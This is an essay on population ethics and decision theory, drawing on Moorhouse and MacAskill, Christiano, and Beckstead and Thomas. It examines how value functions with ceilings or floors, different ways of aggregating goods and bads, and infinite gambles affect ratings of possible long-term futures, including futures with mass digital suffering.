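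Comfortable dependence shows how much the choice between adding and multiplying matters. Suppose it scores 0.9 on happiness, health, security and variety, and 0.1 on self-government. The average of the five scores is 0.74, which looks like a good future with one serious fault. The product is 0.07. If self-government also scored 0.9, the product would be 0.59, so the single failure removes almost nine tenths of the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with a person who has everything else but suffers from chronic pain or severe depression, and whose welfare may be closer to that of an average life than the best lives.

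The model illustrates fragility, but its numbers aren't forecasts. Nobody has shown that there are five factors, or that each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. How well a society reasons might affect many of them at once. If all five factors always had the same value, the average product would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, and about one future in eight would be mostly great.

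The number of factors also affects how much anyone can achieve. A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the authors' summary of the essay, pointed out that if value is extremely fragile, people who fix one problem will still get many others wrong. With a hundred factors, perfecting one doubles the average product, but only from about 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup> to about 1.6 × 10<sup>−30</sup>. MacAskill agreed that this holds for a hundred factors but thought it might be different for five, and he added that people could try to improve many factors together.

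James Brobin makes a more basic objection in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (2026). The model multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, so it can never give a future a negative value, but he thinks futures with negative value aren't difficult to imagine. Humanity might, for example, spread suffering wildlife across the universe, deny digital minds any moral consideration, or punish wrongdoers excessively. If such futures are a real possibility, efforts to increase humanity's power could do harm that the model can't represent.

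Letting the factors run from −1 to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because two negative factors multiply to a positive score. Permanent tyranny might score −0.8 on happiness and −0.9 on freedom, which gives +0.72, a better score than most pleasant futures would get. With five factors that are each as likely to be negative as positive, half of all futures would have a positive score, and fifteen sixteenths of those would have two or four negative factors.

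Someone could instead let only happiness be negative and keep the other factors between 0 and 1. This works for population size, since a larger miserable population is worse than a smaller one, but not for freedom. If happiness is −0.8, the product is −0.72 when freedom is 0.9 and only −0.08 when freedom is 0.1, so taking away miserable people's freedom would count as improving their future.

Brobin is therefore right that the model can't represent very bad futures, and changing the range of the factors won't fix this. The problem is less damaging to the essay than it sounds, because the model is meant to show how a future can be better than extinction and still miss most of its potential. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explains that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep their argument focused, not because they consider them negligible or very unlikely.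 But a rater who wants to rate permanent tyranny and common-sense utopia on one scale needs a rule that can weigh goods against bads.

### Subtracting before or after the curve

On the total view, a future's value is its goods minus its bads, so adding goods can raise the value without limit. Many people think instead that value levels off as goods increase. A rater can represent this with a function that rises steeply at first and then flattens out, such as *f*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 2), where *x* is the amount of good. One unit of good scores 0.33, two score 0.5, eight score 0.8, and no amount scores 1. If bads mirror goods, one unit of bad scores −0.33, and so on.

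The rater must decide when to apply the function to a future that contains both goods and bads. Under joint aggregation, she subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the function to what is left. Under separate aggregation, she applies it to the goods and the bads separately, then combines the results. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to one with 5 units of good and no bad.

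| | 10 goods, 1 bad | 5 goods, no bad | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint aggregation | *f*(9) = 0.82 | *f*(5) = 0.71 | 10 goods, 1 bad |
| Separate aggregation | *f*(10) − *f*(1) = 0.50 | *f*(5) = 0.71 | 5 goods, no bad |

The order reverses because the goods are on the flat part of the curve while the single bad is on the steep part. Under separate aggregation, the first unit of bad subtracts 0.33, and the last five units of good add only 0.12. The reversal depends on how quickly value levels off. With *x*/(*x* + 100), which is still nearly straight at these amounts, the future with 10 goods and 1 bad is better whether goods and bads are aggregated separately or together.

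The curve makes a difference only if the rater applies it to the difference humanity makes and leaves out everything beyond humanity's reach. If she counted the whole universe, and it already contained a million units of good, adding ten more would raise the score almost exactly twice as much as adding five, so the levelling-off would have no practical effect. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that leaving out the rest of the universe has an odd result, because it can rank one option above another that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

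If common-sense utopia contains eight units of good, *f* gives it a score of 0.8, which happens to be the figure Moorhouse and MacAskill use for views on which value soon levels off. The next table uses the same measure for larger futures, with a star system full of suffering counting as eight units of bad.

| Future | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Common-sense utopia, with digital minds suffering around a million other stars | −1.00 | −0.20 |
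| A million happy star systems and a million suffering ones | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with one more happy star system | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Happy lives around every reachable star except one, which is full of suffering | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The third and fourth rows show the main problem with joint aggregation. Two million star systems, half of them full of suffering, are exactly as good as extinction, and one more happy system makes that future as good as common-sense utopia. A shift of 36 units, from suffering outweighing happiness by 18 to happiness outweighing suffering by 18, raises the score from −0.9 (worse than extinction) to 0.9 (near-best). Those 36 units are about one part in 440,000 of everything in that future, and the share would be even smaller in a larger future. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "scale tipping" and find it strange, since a million star systems are full of suffering either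 way.

Applying a bounded function to total welfare has another drawback, discussed in a philosophy talk at the Australian National University. It can rank one option below another even when the first gives every person better prospects. Suppose two people can each have a welfare of 5 for certain, which makes 10 in total and scores 0.83. The alternative is a coin toss that gives both people 11 or both 0. Each person's expected welfare rises to 5.5, but the expected score falls to 0.46. A defender could reply that the coin toss risks leaving everybody with nothing, and that a sensible person might turn it down on behalf of the group even if each member would accept it.

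Separate aggregation has the opposite fault to scale tipping. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the number of stars within humanity's possible reach at 10<sup>22</sup>. In the last row of the table, all but one of them support happy lives, yet the future scores only 0.20, well short of mostly-great. With this function, a quarter of a star system's worth of suffering holds the score at 0.5. One bad star system among 10<sup>22</sup> is the same share as about four millionths of a cent out of the world's wealth today, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at $400 trillion. The score would be even lower if bads counted for more than goods, or if their badness had no limit.

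This is hard to believe of an otherwise perfect civilisation, but easier when one thinks about the beings around that one star, who are as numerous as the people in common-sense utopia and suffer as much as those people flourish. The Center on Long-Term Risk's example of 10<sup>35</sup> happy individuals and 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy ones divides opinion in the same way. If each individual counts equally, this future scores almost 1 under joint aggregation and almost 0, the score for extinction, under separate aggregation.

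Separate aggregation also requires deciding what counts as one good or one bad. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* objected that the unit could be a moment, a life, a galaxy or something else. A life with ten units of good moments and one unit of bad scores 0.82 if the whole life is counted as nine units of good, but 0.50 if its moments are counted separately. The idea of separate aggregation gives no reason to prefer one unit over the others, yet the choice makes as much difference here as the choice between joint and separate aggregation.

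Some difficulties remain when lives are the unit. Greaves describes a rule that the philosopher Theodore Sider constructed in 1991. It lists happy people from the best off down and miserable people from the worst off up, and gives each person on a list slightly less weight than the one before. The rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, and adding someone with a life worth living never makes things worse. But suppose each weight is 1% smaller than the last, and Jim has a welfare of 100 and Bob has 20. Together they score 119.8. If Jim gave Bob 40 units, so that both had 60, they would score 119.4. The rule therefore implies that sharing equally would make things worse, even if both of them then became very slightly happier. Sider built the rule to show that those two attractive features could be combined, and didn't propose it as the right one.

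The commenter who objected to separate aggregation favours the total view, but suggested that a variable-value view is more plausible than the bounded views that Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss. This view multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that levels off, except that bad futures keep getting worse in proportion to their size. It prevents scale tipping, because adding one happy star system to two million barely changes the average. MacAskill agreed, but noted that the view still requires ignoring the rest of the universe, and that a rater using it can no longer judge one part of a future without knowing about the others. The view would also probably make near-term extinction look very attractive, because it limits how good a future can be but not how bad.

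## Whether badness has a limit

How bad a future could be depends on both physics and values. Physics determines whether there is a worst feasible future, one that nobody could make worse with the matter and energy within reach. Whether a value function has a lower bound depends on the values it represents.

A worst feasible future can exist even if badness has no limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate a moral view with no such limit, and they still give the worst feasible future a definite score, −10,000. On that view, the score is no lower only because resources are limited, and doubling them could lower it to about −20,000. On a view where badness has a limit just below −1, doubling the resources would hardly change the score.

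### What physics allows

The amount of suffering in a future depends on how many minds suffer, for how long and how intensely. A star's energy can power many minds briefly or fewer minds for longer. If there are 10<sup>22</sup> stars within reach and each could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds, 10<sup>47</sup> minds could suffer at once. Both that number and the energy available to run those minds are finite.

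Even with finite resources, a worst feasible future exists only if the suffering per unit of resources is also limited. If better technology could always produce more suffering from each joule of energy, someone could always build a worse future with the same resources.

Nobody knows how intense suffering could become. Sotala and Gloor note that future technologies may create states of mind worse than present biology permits. Even within human experience, the extremes may be far from the ordinary. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. These ratios are rough because people can't measure their own experiences precisely. Human brains are also very similar, and minds built differently might have a much wider range.

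An observation by a reader of Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the intensity of suffering has a limit. Physics may restrict how much information a region of space can hold. If so, the part of space and time that humanity can reach before the universe runs down has only finitely many possible histories. If it is also true that a mind's suffering depends only on its physical state, and that no state involves infinite suffering, then one of those histories must be the worst, because any finite list of numbers has a lowest entry. This argument works without knowing what suffering is, but it doesn't show how bad the worst history would be.

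Estimates of what is within reach can also change. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, astronomers began to realise around the 1920s that the universe humanity could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. The Center on Long-Term Risk also mentions the possibility, which it considers unlikely, that physics would allow a powerful AI to create new universes or enlarge this one, and so create new suffering.

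If humanity could affect only a finite part of an infinite universe, the worst it could do would still be finite. But the universe as a whole might already contain infinite suffering, in which case adding everything up would give the same infinite total however good or bad life on Earth was. Counting only what differs between the futures being compared avoids this problem.

If humanity could cause infinite suffering, for example by keeping a mind in torment forever, that solution would no longer work. A future with one such mind and a future with a billion would both contain infinite suffering, although the second is plainly worse. According to *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), present knowledge of cosmology doesn't rule out infinite outcomes.

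### Pain and pleasure per unit of energy

If there is a worst feasible future, it might be about as bad as the best feasible future is good, or far worse. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) treats this as a question about energy for people who think that only pleasure and pain matter. He imagines computers that produce as much pleasure per joule as possible ("hedonium") or as much pain ("dolorium"). If a civilisation spread across the galaxy and used a sizeable share of its resources on either, human and animal life would make up a negligible part of the total.

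Shulman's default guess is that a joule would produce as many units of pain in dolorium as units of pleasure in hedonium. Both kinds of feeling need similar connections to memory, decisions and conscious reflection, so he sees no reason why one should take more energy than the other. If he is right, and a unit of pain counts as much as a unit of pleasure, the worst feasible future scores −1. If a joule produced ten times as many units of pain as of pleasure, the worst feasible future would score −10. If each unit of pain also counted a thousand times as much as a unit of pleasure, it would score −10,000.

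Human experience seems to suggest that pain can be more extreme than pleasure. Shulman thinks the pleasure of an orgasm may be weaker than the pain of a deadly injury. His evolutionary explanation is that an animal that dies loses all its later chances to reproduce, while one that misses a mating loses only one. The writer Gwern adds in a comment that pleasure seems hard to induce, whereas stimulating the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord is enough to cause horrific pain.

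These are arguments rather than measurements, and some people have reported extraordinary pleasure. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Dostoevsky, who wrote that a few seconds of the happiness his epilepsy brought him were worth ten years of life. Taken literally, this means five seconds of that happiness were worth a period about 60 million times as long. They suspect he was exaggerating. Even so, the best human experiences may seem weaker than the worst partly because fewer people have had them.

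Shulman's main reply is that designed minds need not share the asymmetry between pain and pleasure found in evolved ones. Pain and pleasure evolved to control behaviour, but the makers of hedonium would design it to maximise pleasure. Gwern objected that an organism has far more ways to be dead than healthy, so one might expect more painful states of mind than pleasant ones. Shulman answered that animals evolved to feel pain when damaged because it helped them survive, and that an artificial mind doesn't have to be built the same way.

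Shulman's answer seems right, but it only removes one reason to expect pain to take fewer resources to produce than pleasure. It isn't evidence that they take the same amount. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* discusses whether artificial minds could be motivated by "gradients of bliss" instead of pain, feeling merely less wonderful when something went wrong. The essay admits to great confusion about why animals have both feelings.

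Knutsson (2017) doubts that Shulman's question has a clear meaning. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride uses less energy, which nobody could answer without knowing what counts as one unit of each. One proposed unit is the smallest difference in feeling that someone can notice. But engineers could design a machine that registered a huge number of tiny differences, and people might not think it was suffering especially badly. Knutsson also points out that even if dolorium and hedonium were equally efficient to run, dolorium might be easier to build. Shulman compares total amounts, so he could be right even if the most intense pain were far more intense than the most intense pleasure.

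Some accounts of pleasure imply that it has a limit and suffering doesn't. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes some Epicurean views on which pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. Sotala and Gloor describe a related view, also found in Buddhism, on which pleasure is valuable only because it distracts people from cravings and discomforts. On this view, someone absorbed in her work or calm in meditation lacks nothing, so more intense pleasure wouldn't improve her state. If these accounts are right, the best future might contain only contented minds, and engineering couldn't make it as good as the worst future is bad.

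### What happens near a floor

Moorhouse and MacAskill think any meaningful floor on how bad a future can be is implausible. They give one argument against a floor under separate aggregation, which scores goods and bads separately, and another under joint aggregation, which subtracts bads from goods before scoring. Both arguments concern futures already close to the floor.

The function *x*/(*x* + 2) gives common-sense utopia's eight units of good a score of 0.8. If bads are scored the same way but with a negative sign, no future can score below −1. A future with a million units of bad and no good, equivalent to 125,000 star systems full of suffering, scores −0.999998, so adding more suffering can lower the score by at most another 0.000002.

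Under separate aggregation, about four millionths of a unit of good is enough to make up for multiplying the suffering in 125,000 star systems by a trillion. If a hundred billion happy people amount to eight units, four millionths of a unit is the happiness of 50,000 people. A rater with this value function would have to approve of creating those 50,000 people even if doing so caused that increase in suffering.

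Under joint aggregation, she would have to accept a reckless gamble. Suppose a coin toss either adds a million units of good, which raises the score to 0, or multiplies the suffering by a trillion, which lowers it to almost exactly −1. Its expected score is about −0.5, so the gamble looks much better than leaving things as they are. She would still take it if the chance of the good result were only slightly better than one in 500,000.

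The objection to floors is that each additional victim suffers as much as the ones before, yet this value function gives their suffering almost no weight because so many others are already suffering. A defender of floors could correctly reply that people have poor intuitions about very large numbers, but the objection doesn't depend on picturing a trillion times as much suffering.

Beckstead and Thomas raise the related problem that how close the total is to the floor can depend on what happened long ago in distant galaxies. If enough suffering took place there, preventing a genocide on Earth would hardly change the score. A rater can exclude distant galaxies by scoring only the difference humanity makes, but past suffering in humanity's own history can then make present suffering matter less in the same way.

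They also give an argument that works even if only a small number of people are at risk. They present it with lives saved, but it works the same way with people tortured:

1. Start with a 10% chance that 1,000 people are tortured.
2. Change this to a 9.9% chance that 10,000 people are tortured and a 0.1% chance that 999 are. This is surely worse, because in 99 out of 100 cases in which anyone would have been tortured, there are now ten times as many victims, and in the remaining case there is only one fewer.
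3. Repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller one by one.
4. After a thousand changes, there is a 9.9% chance that 10<sup>1,003</sup> people are tortured and a 0.1% chance that nobody is.

Each change slightly lowers the probability of torture but adds victims. If every change makes things worse, the result is far worse than the starting point. But if the torture of 1,000 people already brings the score to within 1% of the floor, a rater who goes by expected score has to call a change that lowers the probability from 10% to 9.9% an improvement, because the extra victims lower the expected score too little to offset the drop in probability.

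The floor also changes how the five example futures compare. Both columns of the table use the same function for goods. In the column without a floor, each unit of bad subtracts half a point, which is about the rate for the first small amounts of bad in the other column. In permanent tyranny, ten billion people have lives as bad as those in common-sense utopia are good. Mass digital suffering happens in a universe without humans.

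| Example future | Floor at −1 | No floor |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Comfortable dependence, assumed to be worth 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent tyranny | −0.29 | −0.4 |
| Mass digital suffering around a million stars | −1.00 | −4 million |
| The same around two million stars | −1.00 | −8 million |

The order is the same in both columns, apart from the near tie at the bottom of the first. But suppose someone's only alternative to certain tyranny is a gamble between extinction and mass digital suffering around a million stars. With the floor, she should take the gamble if the chance of mass digital suffering is below about 29%, but without the floor, that chance has to be below one in ten million.

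### A gamble with an infinite expected loss

Removing the floor causes a different problem, because a gamble can then have an infinite expected loss. In a reversed version of the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss results in 2 units of suffering, on the second 4, on the third 8, and on the *n*th 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of the first heads coming on toss *n* is 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, so each possibility adds (1/2<sup>*n*</sup>) × 2<sup>*n*</sup> = 1 unit to the expected loss. There are infinitely many possibilities, so the expected loss is infinite.

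Yet the gamble has a 99.8% chance of causing no more than 512 units of suffering. Someone who goes by expected value should accept a trillion units for certain rather than face it. She should also accept them to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of facing it, because a millionth of an infinite loss is still infinite. And a second version of the gamble that always caused one extra unit of suffering would clearly be worse, but its expected loss would be no higher.

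Two separate gambles of this kind create a stranger problem. Once the first is over, its result is a finite loss, and she should prefer that loss, whatever its size, to facing the second gamble. So the second gamble is worse than every possible result of the first. But before any coin is tossed, the two gambles are exactly alike, so neither can be worse.

None of this happens if losses have a limit. If no loss could exceed 10<sup>47</sup> units, the expected loss would be only about 157. A rater who was certain of such a physical limit could avoid the paradox without a floor. But people have been wrong about the size of the universe before, so complete certainty seems unreasonable. Christiano argues that people who think value could be unlimited should give some probability to facing a gamble like this one, and then every decision they make has an infinite expected value.

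### What Christiano proved

Christiano showed that the paradox arises even without calculating expected values. His proof doesn't assume a value function, or even that people can compare all prospects or rank them transitively. He states it for good outcomes, but it works equally well for bad ones.

Suppose an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as bad as the one before, such as losses of 1, 3, 9 and 27 units. "More than twice as bad" here means that a 50% chance of the next loss and a 50% chance of no loss is worse than a certainty of the current loss. The table shows the start of a lottery over these losses, and a coin toss that could replace each loss.

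| Loss | Chance | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | Coin toss between 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | Coin toss between 0 and 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | Coin toss between 0 and 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | Coin toss between 0 and 27 |

Every replacement is worse than the loss it replaces, so the new lottery should be worse than the old one. But the new chance of losing nothing is half of the total probability, or 1/2. The chance of losing 1 is half of 1/2, or 1/4, the chance of losing 3 is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on. These are the same chances as in the old lottery, so the lottery is worse than itself.

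The proof uses three assumptions: that outcomes can get worse without limit, that no prospect is worse than another that is also worse than it, and that replacing every outcome of a lottery with something worse makes the lottery worse. No ranking can satisfy all three. Christiano considers several ways out:

- Giving up unlimited badness is by far the easiest. But if someone really does consider each outcome in the series more than twice as bad as the last, it isn't clear that she can just decide otherwise.
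- People can give up the rule about replacements for lotteries with infinite expected losses, and say that no two such lotteries can be compared. Then even doubling the chance of every bad outcome needn't make things worse.
- They can ignore very small probabilities. Christiano finds this much less appealing, because it breaks the rule about replacements even for lotteries with a few outcomes.
- They can allow only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Christiano replies that a child may go on to face any of infinitely many decisions, so even an ordinary choice about how to raise it seems to have infinitely many possible outcomes.

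Several readers thought the problem was the probabilities. One of them accepted unlimited value as long as extreme events were unlikely enough. If a loss of 2<sup>*n*</sup> had a chance of 3/4<sup>*n*</sup> instead of 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, the expected loss would be 3 units. This avoids the paradox, but only if probabilities fall that fast. Christiano thinks they don't. He thinks his own uncertainty about how many happy people there are gives an infinite expected number, as in the St Petersburg gamble.

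If goods are unlimited too, the contradiction gets worse. Suppose a lottery gives a 1/2 chance of gaining 1, a 1/4 chance of losing 3, a 1/8 chance of gaining 9, a 1/16 chance of losing 27, and so on. Multiplied by their chances, the first five outcomes are +0.5, −0.75, +1.125, −1.6875 and about +2.53. Pairing each gain with the loss after it makes every pair negative, so the lottery seems worse than nothing. But if the first gain is set aside and each loss is paired with the gain after it, every part is positive, and the same lottery seems better than nothing.

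Christiano needs only a very modest rule to reach this contradiction: if every prospect in a mixture is worse than some outcome, the mixture is also worse than that outcome, and likewise for better. The contradiction doesn't arise if value is unlimited in only one direction. This is true of the view that Moorhouse and MacAskill find perhaps the least implausible of the bounded views they consider, which has a ceiling on goods but no meaningful floor, and aggregates goods and bads separately. That view avoids the contradiction about gains and losses, but it still has the problem of the lottery that is worse than itself.

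### Timid, reckless or inconsistent

Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar dilemma without infinite gambles. In their example, the devil offers a dying woman a series of trades. She starts with a ticket for one more year of happy life, and each trade makes the promised time ten times as long and 0.1% less likely. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 trades she has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of getting any extra life.

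With suffering instead of happiness, the series begins with a year of torment for certain. Next comes a 99.9% chance of ten years, then a 99.8% chance of a hundred, and each prospect seems worse than the one before. The last is a chance of less than one in 10<sup>21</sup> of 10<sup>50,000</sup> years. There are three possible responses:

- One is to accept that the last prospect is worse than the first, and choose a year of certain torment to avoid it. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless.
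- Another is to say that at some point in the series a slightly lower chance of torment is no worse, however much longer the torment lasts. They call this timid.
- The third is to say that every prospect is worse than the one before, but the last isn't worse than the first. This gives up transitivity.

They prove that every theory of uncertain prospects must have one of these features. For someone who judges prospects by expected value, being timid about suffering is the same as treating its badness as limited, and being reckless about it is the same as treating its badness as unlimited.

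They consider all three unpalatable and aren't inclined to give up transitivity. Of the other two, they think timidity is especially implausible for suffering, because each additional year of bad life doesn't seem less bad than the one before. They also show that timidity makes people extremely willing to take risks once things are bad enough, as in the coin toss near the floor.

But a reckless person must reject at least one of two very plausible principles. The first is that one prospect is at least as bad as another if it turns out at least as badly whatever happens. The second is that one prospect is worse than another if it is worse than every possible result of the other. If she accepts transitivity and the first principle, she must also consider any chance of infinite suffering, however small, worse than a certainty of any finite amount.

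Beckstead and Thomas imagine an advanced civilisation that could build a utopia but instead spends nearly all its resources trying to produce infinite value, even though it is almost sure, correctly, that it can't. The equivalent for suffering would be a civilisation that spends nearly all its resources guarding against an infinite hell that isn't possible.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, replying to their paper in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), suggests that people needn't choose between these options. He regards decision theory as a tool that fails when values are huge, and thinks people can then set it aside without being irrational, as humans have done for most of their history. This is reasonable advice for someone facing the devil's trades, but it is less help to someone rating futures with superintelligence, who still has to compare them even though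 their values may be huge.

### A floor out of reach

A floor far below anything physically possible avoids many of these problems. Suppose no feasible future contains more than 10<sup>47</sup> units of suffering, and a rater gives *x* units a score of −*x*/(1 + *x*/10<sup>60</sup>). Her scores can't fall below −10<sup>60</sup>, so the reversed St Petersburg gamble has an expected score of only about −200. At 10<sup>47</sup> units, her score differs from −*x* by one part in ten trillion. Twice as much suffering is therefore almost exactly twice as bad in every feasible future, so Moorhouse and MacAskill's two arguments don't apply there. This may be why they object only to a "meaningful" floor.

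Such a floor is artificial. Nothing about suffering makes 10<sup>60</sup> a better choice than 10<sup>70</sup>, and if physicists discovered that far more suffering was possible, she would have to move the floor or face the old objections. She would also still be timid in imaginary cases with even larger numbers. But those cases seem less troubling than a value function that gives no weight to suffering on a scale that could actually occur.

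A closer floor is also hard to keep if the rater has any doubt about it. Suppose she is 99% confident in a view with a floor at −1 and gives a 1% chance to a view with no floor, on which mass digital suffering scores −10,000. If she weights the two scores by her confidence and treats their units as equal, the average is −0.99 − 100 = −100.99. For a future that scored −1 billion without a floor, the average would be about −10 million. Beckstead and Thomas prove the general result that any confidence in a view without a limit removes the limit from a person's own preferences, if she handles moral uncertainty by expected value and always prefers an option that is better on every view she takes seriously. The rater can avoid this by following only the view she finds most likely, but then her 1% confidence in the other view has no influence.

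### When no amount of good is enough

People with suffering-focused views give preventing suffering more weight than creating happiness. The weaker versions have what the Center on Long-Term Risk calls an exchange rate, the amount of happiness that makes up for a given amount of suffering. Even at a rate of a thousand to one, enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. On stronger versions, no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering of a certain amount or kind.

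Some of these stronger views include a floor. If goods can add at most 1 to a future's score and bads can subtract at most 10,000, the score has a floor, but a future with enough suffering is worse than extinction however much happiness it contains. The view with a ceiling on goods and no floor under bads has the same consequence. Other people focus on the kind of suffering instead of the amount, and hold that nothing can make up for torture. Sotala and Gloor find this intuition in absolute moral prohibitions of torture and in Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of a single child.

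The best argument for these views depends on who would have a complaint. Suppose someone could create a civilisation of 10<sup>35</sup> happy people, but only if one other person was tortured for life. If she refuses, nobody misses the happiness, because the happy people never exist. But if she goes ahead, the tortured person suffers terribly and gets nothing from the others' happiness. Sotala and Gloor describe the underlying idea that it isn't bad for anyone never to have been created, but it is bad to exist and be badly off.

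This argument is strong against creating happy people at a victim's expense. It applies much less to people who already exist, since they would have a complaint if someone let them die to prevent another person's torture.

It is also hard to rank worlds consistently if adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, a difficulty for which Sotala and Gloor cite Greaves. On that view, adding someone with a welfare of 50 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding the same person with a welfare of 100. The two resulting worlds are therefore equally good, although the person is much better off in the second and nobody is worse off. Some philosophers avoid this by treating a new life as neutral only if it contains no suffering or frustrated wishes. On their views, adding a wonderful life with one headache makes the world worse.

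If nothing can make up for torture, common-sense utopia is probably worse than extinction. Its people suffer very little, but over a long enough history some of them would surely have accidents as painful as torture. The same is true of comfortable dependence. Someone might instead think that nothing can make up for suffering beyond a certain amount. If that amount is high enough, they can prefer both futures to extinction and still think that nothing could make up for permanent tyranny or mass digital suffering.

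The main objection to drawing a line at torture uses a sequence of slightly milder pains. Torturing ten people seems worse than torturing one, even if the pain is 1% less intense. Making the pain another 1% milder and inflicting it on a hundred people seems worse again. After 459 steps, the pain is less than a hundredth as intense as at the start, perhaps no more than a mild headache, and 10<sup>459</sup> people have it. If each step made things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then this many people having the milder pain is worse than one person being tortured.

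Now suppose each of those people also gets a wonderful year, which more than makes up for a headache. The headaches and the wonderful years together are then better than neither. Since the torture is less bad than the headaches, the torture and the same number of wonderful years together must also be better than neither. So some amount of happiness makes up for torture, provided the value of the wonderful years doesn't depend on which suffering accompanies them.

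A defender could answer that one of the steps crosses a line, perhaps where pain stops being unbearable, and that no number of bearable pains is as bad as one unbearable pain. But the pains on either side of the line differ by only 1%. Beckstead and Thomas note that philosophers have also answered arguments of this form by appealing to vagueness. There is no exact point at which pain becomes unbearable, just as there is no exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap. This reply may work better for pain than for the devil's trades. They point out that probability has no natural threshold between high and low, whereas the structure of welfare is more mysterious, so agony and discomfort could differ in kind.

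Someone who puts a ceiling on goods but no floor under bads doesn't need such a line, so she can accept every step. But if enough headaches can be worse than torture, enough headaches can also outweigh everything good. In the table's column without a floor, goods can never add more than 1 point, and two units of bad subtract 1 point. Two units are as bad as 25 billion lives in common-sense utopia are good. If a headache is a millionth as bad as one of those lives is good, then 25,000 trillion headaches, or about one for every 400,000 stars within reach, are enough to make any future worse than extinction.

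## What a small chance of a terrible future does to the rating

A decision about superintelligence could lead to many different futures, so its rating is the expected value of those futures. A small chance of a terrible future can therefore greatly lower the rating of a decision that will almost certainly turn out well.

The lower a terrible future scores, the more a small chance of it lowers the rating. The next table uses the last section's scores to show the chance of disaster at which a good future would be no better than extinction. Permanent tyranny scores −0.4, and mass digital suffering around a million stars scores −1 with a floor on badness and −4 million without one.

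| Good future | If it might become permanent tyranny | If it might become mass digital suffering, with a floor | The same, with no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia (0.8) | 67% | 44% | 1 in 5 million |
| Comfortable dependence (0.3) | 43% | 23% | 1 in 13 million |

A one-in-a-thousand risk of tyranny hardly changes either rating, but the same risk of mass digital suffering overwhelms the rating if badness has no limit, because so many minds would suffer. Someone who counts only humans can ignore the last two columns as long as the humans stay comfortable, so small risks matter much less to her.

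### A safe option and an ambitious one

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. The safe one will probably lead to common-sense utopia. The ambitious one has a good chance of leading to a near-best future (eutopia), but it could also end in extinction or dystopia.

| | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

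They consider three utilitarian views. On the first, value has no limit in either direction. On the second, it has a ceiling and a floor. On the third, it has only a ceiling. Suppose eutopia scores 1 and the dystopia is the worst feasible future. On the second view, the safe option scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.77. The same method gives the other scores.

| View | Common-sense utopia | Dystopia | Safe option | Ambitious option |
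|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

On the third view, the ambitious option's 10% chance of dystopia subtracts 1,000 points and everything else in it adds 0.7, so the option rates far below certain extinction. Even a 0.007% chance of dystopia would cancel the 70% chance of eutopia.

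Yet the dystopia doesn't change which option is better on any of the three views. If extinction replaced it, the ambitious option would score 0.70 on all three, still well above the safe option on the first view and below it on the other two. The dystopia does change how much seems to be at stake on the third view, which matters a great deal to someone who is unsure which view is right.

The −999 score also depends on assuming that the dystopia is as bad as physics allows. Most terrible futures would be much milder. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 of them are permanent tyrannies that score −0.4, and the other is the worst feasible future. The ambitious option then scores 0.7 − 0.04 − 1 = −0.34. This is far above −999 but still worse than extinction, and nearly all of the loss comes from an outcome with a probability of one in ten thousand.

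### Averaging across moral views

Suppose a rater gives each of the three views a one-third chance of being right and averages their scores. Common-sense utopia averages 0.53, so she would give it up for any gamble that has more than a 53% chance of producing the best feasible future and otherwise ends in extinction. The safe option also averages 0.53, and the ambitious one averages −333.

But each view's scores are in a different unit, so averaging them is like adding prices in dollars, yen and rupees without converting them. Taking a simple average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views, which nothing in the views themselves requires. If a point on the first view were worth more than about 1,800 points on either of the others, the ambitious option would have the higher average.

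Moorhouse and MacAskill describe several ways to set the exchange rate. The averages in this table are calculated from their scores, and only the two figures in the same row can be compared with each other.

| What the three views are assumed to agree on | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best feasible future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap between the worst feasible future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
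| The gap between the worst and the best feasible future | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Whatever each pair of views has in common | 167 | 1,667 |

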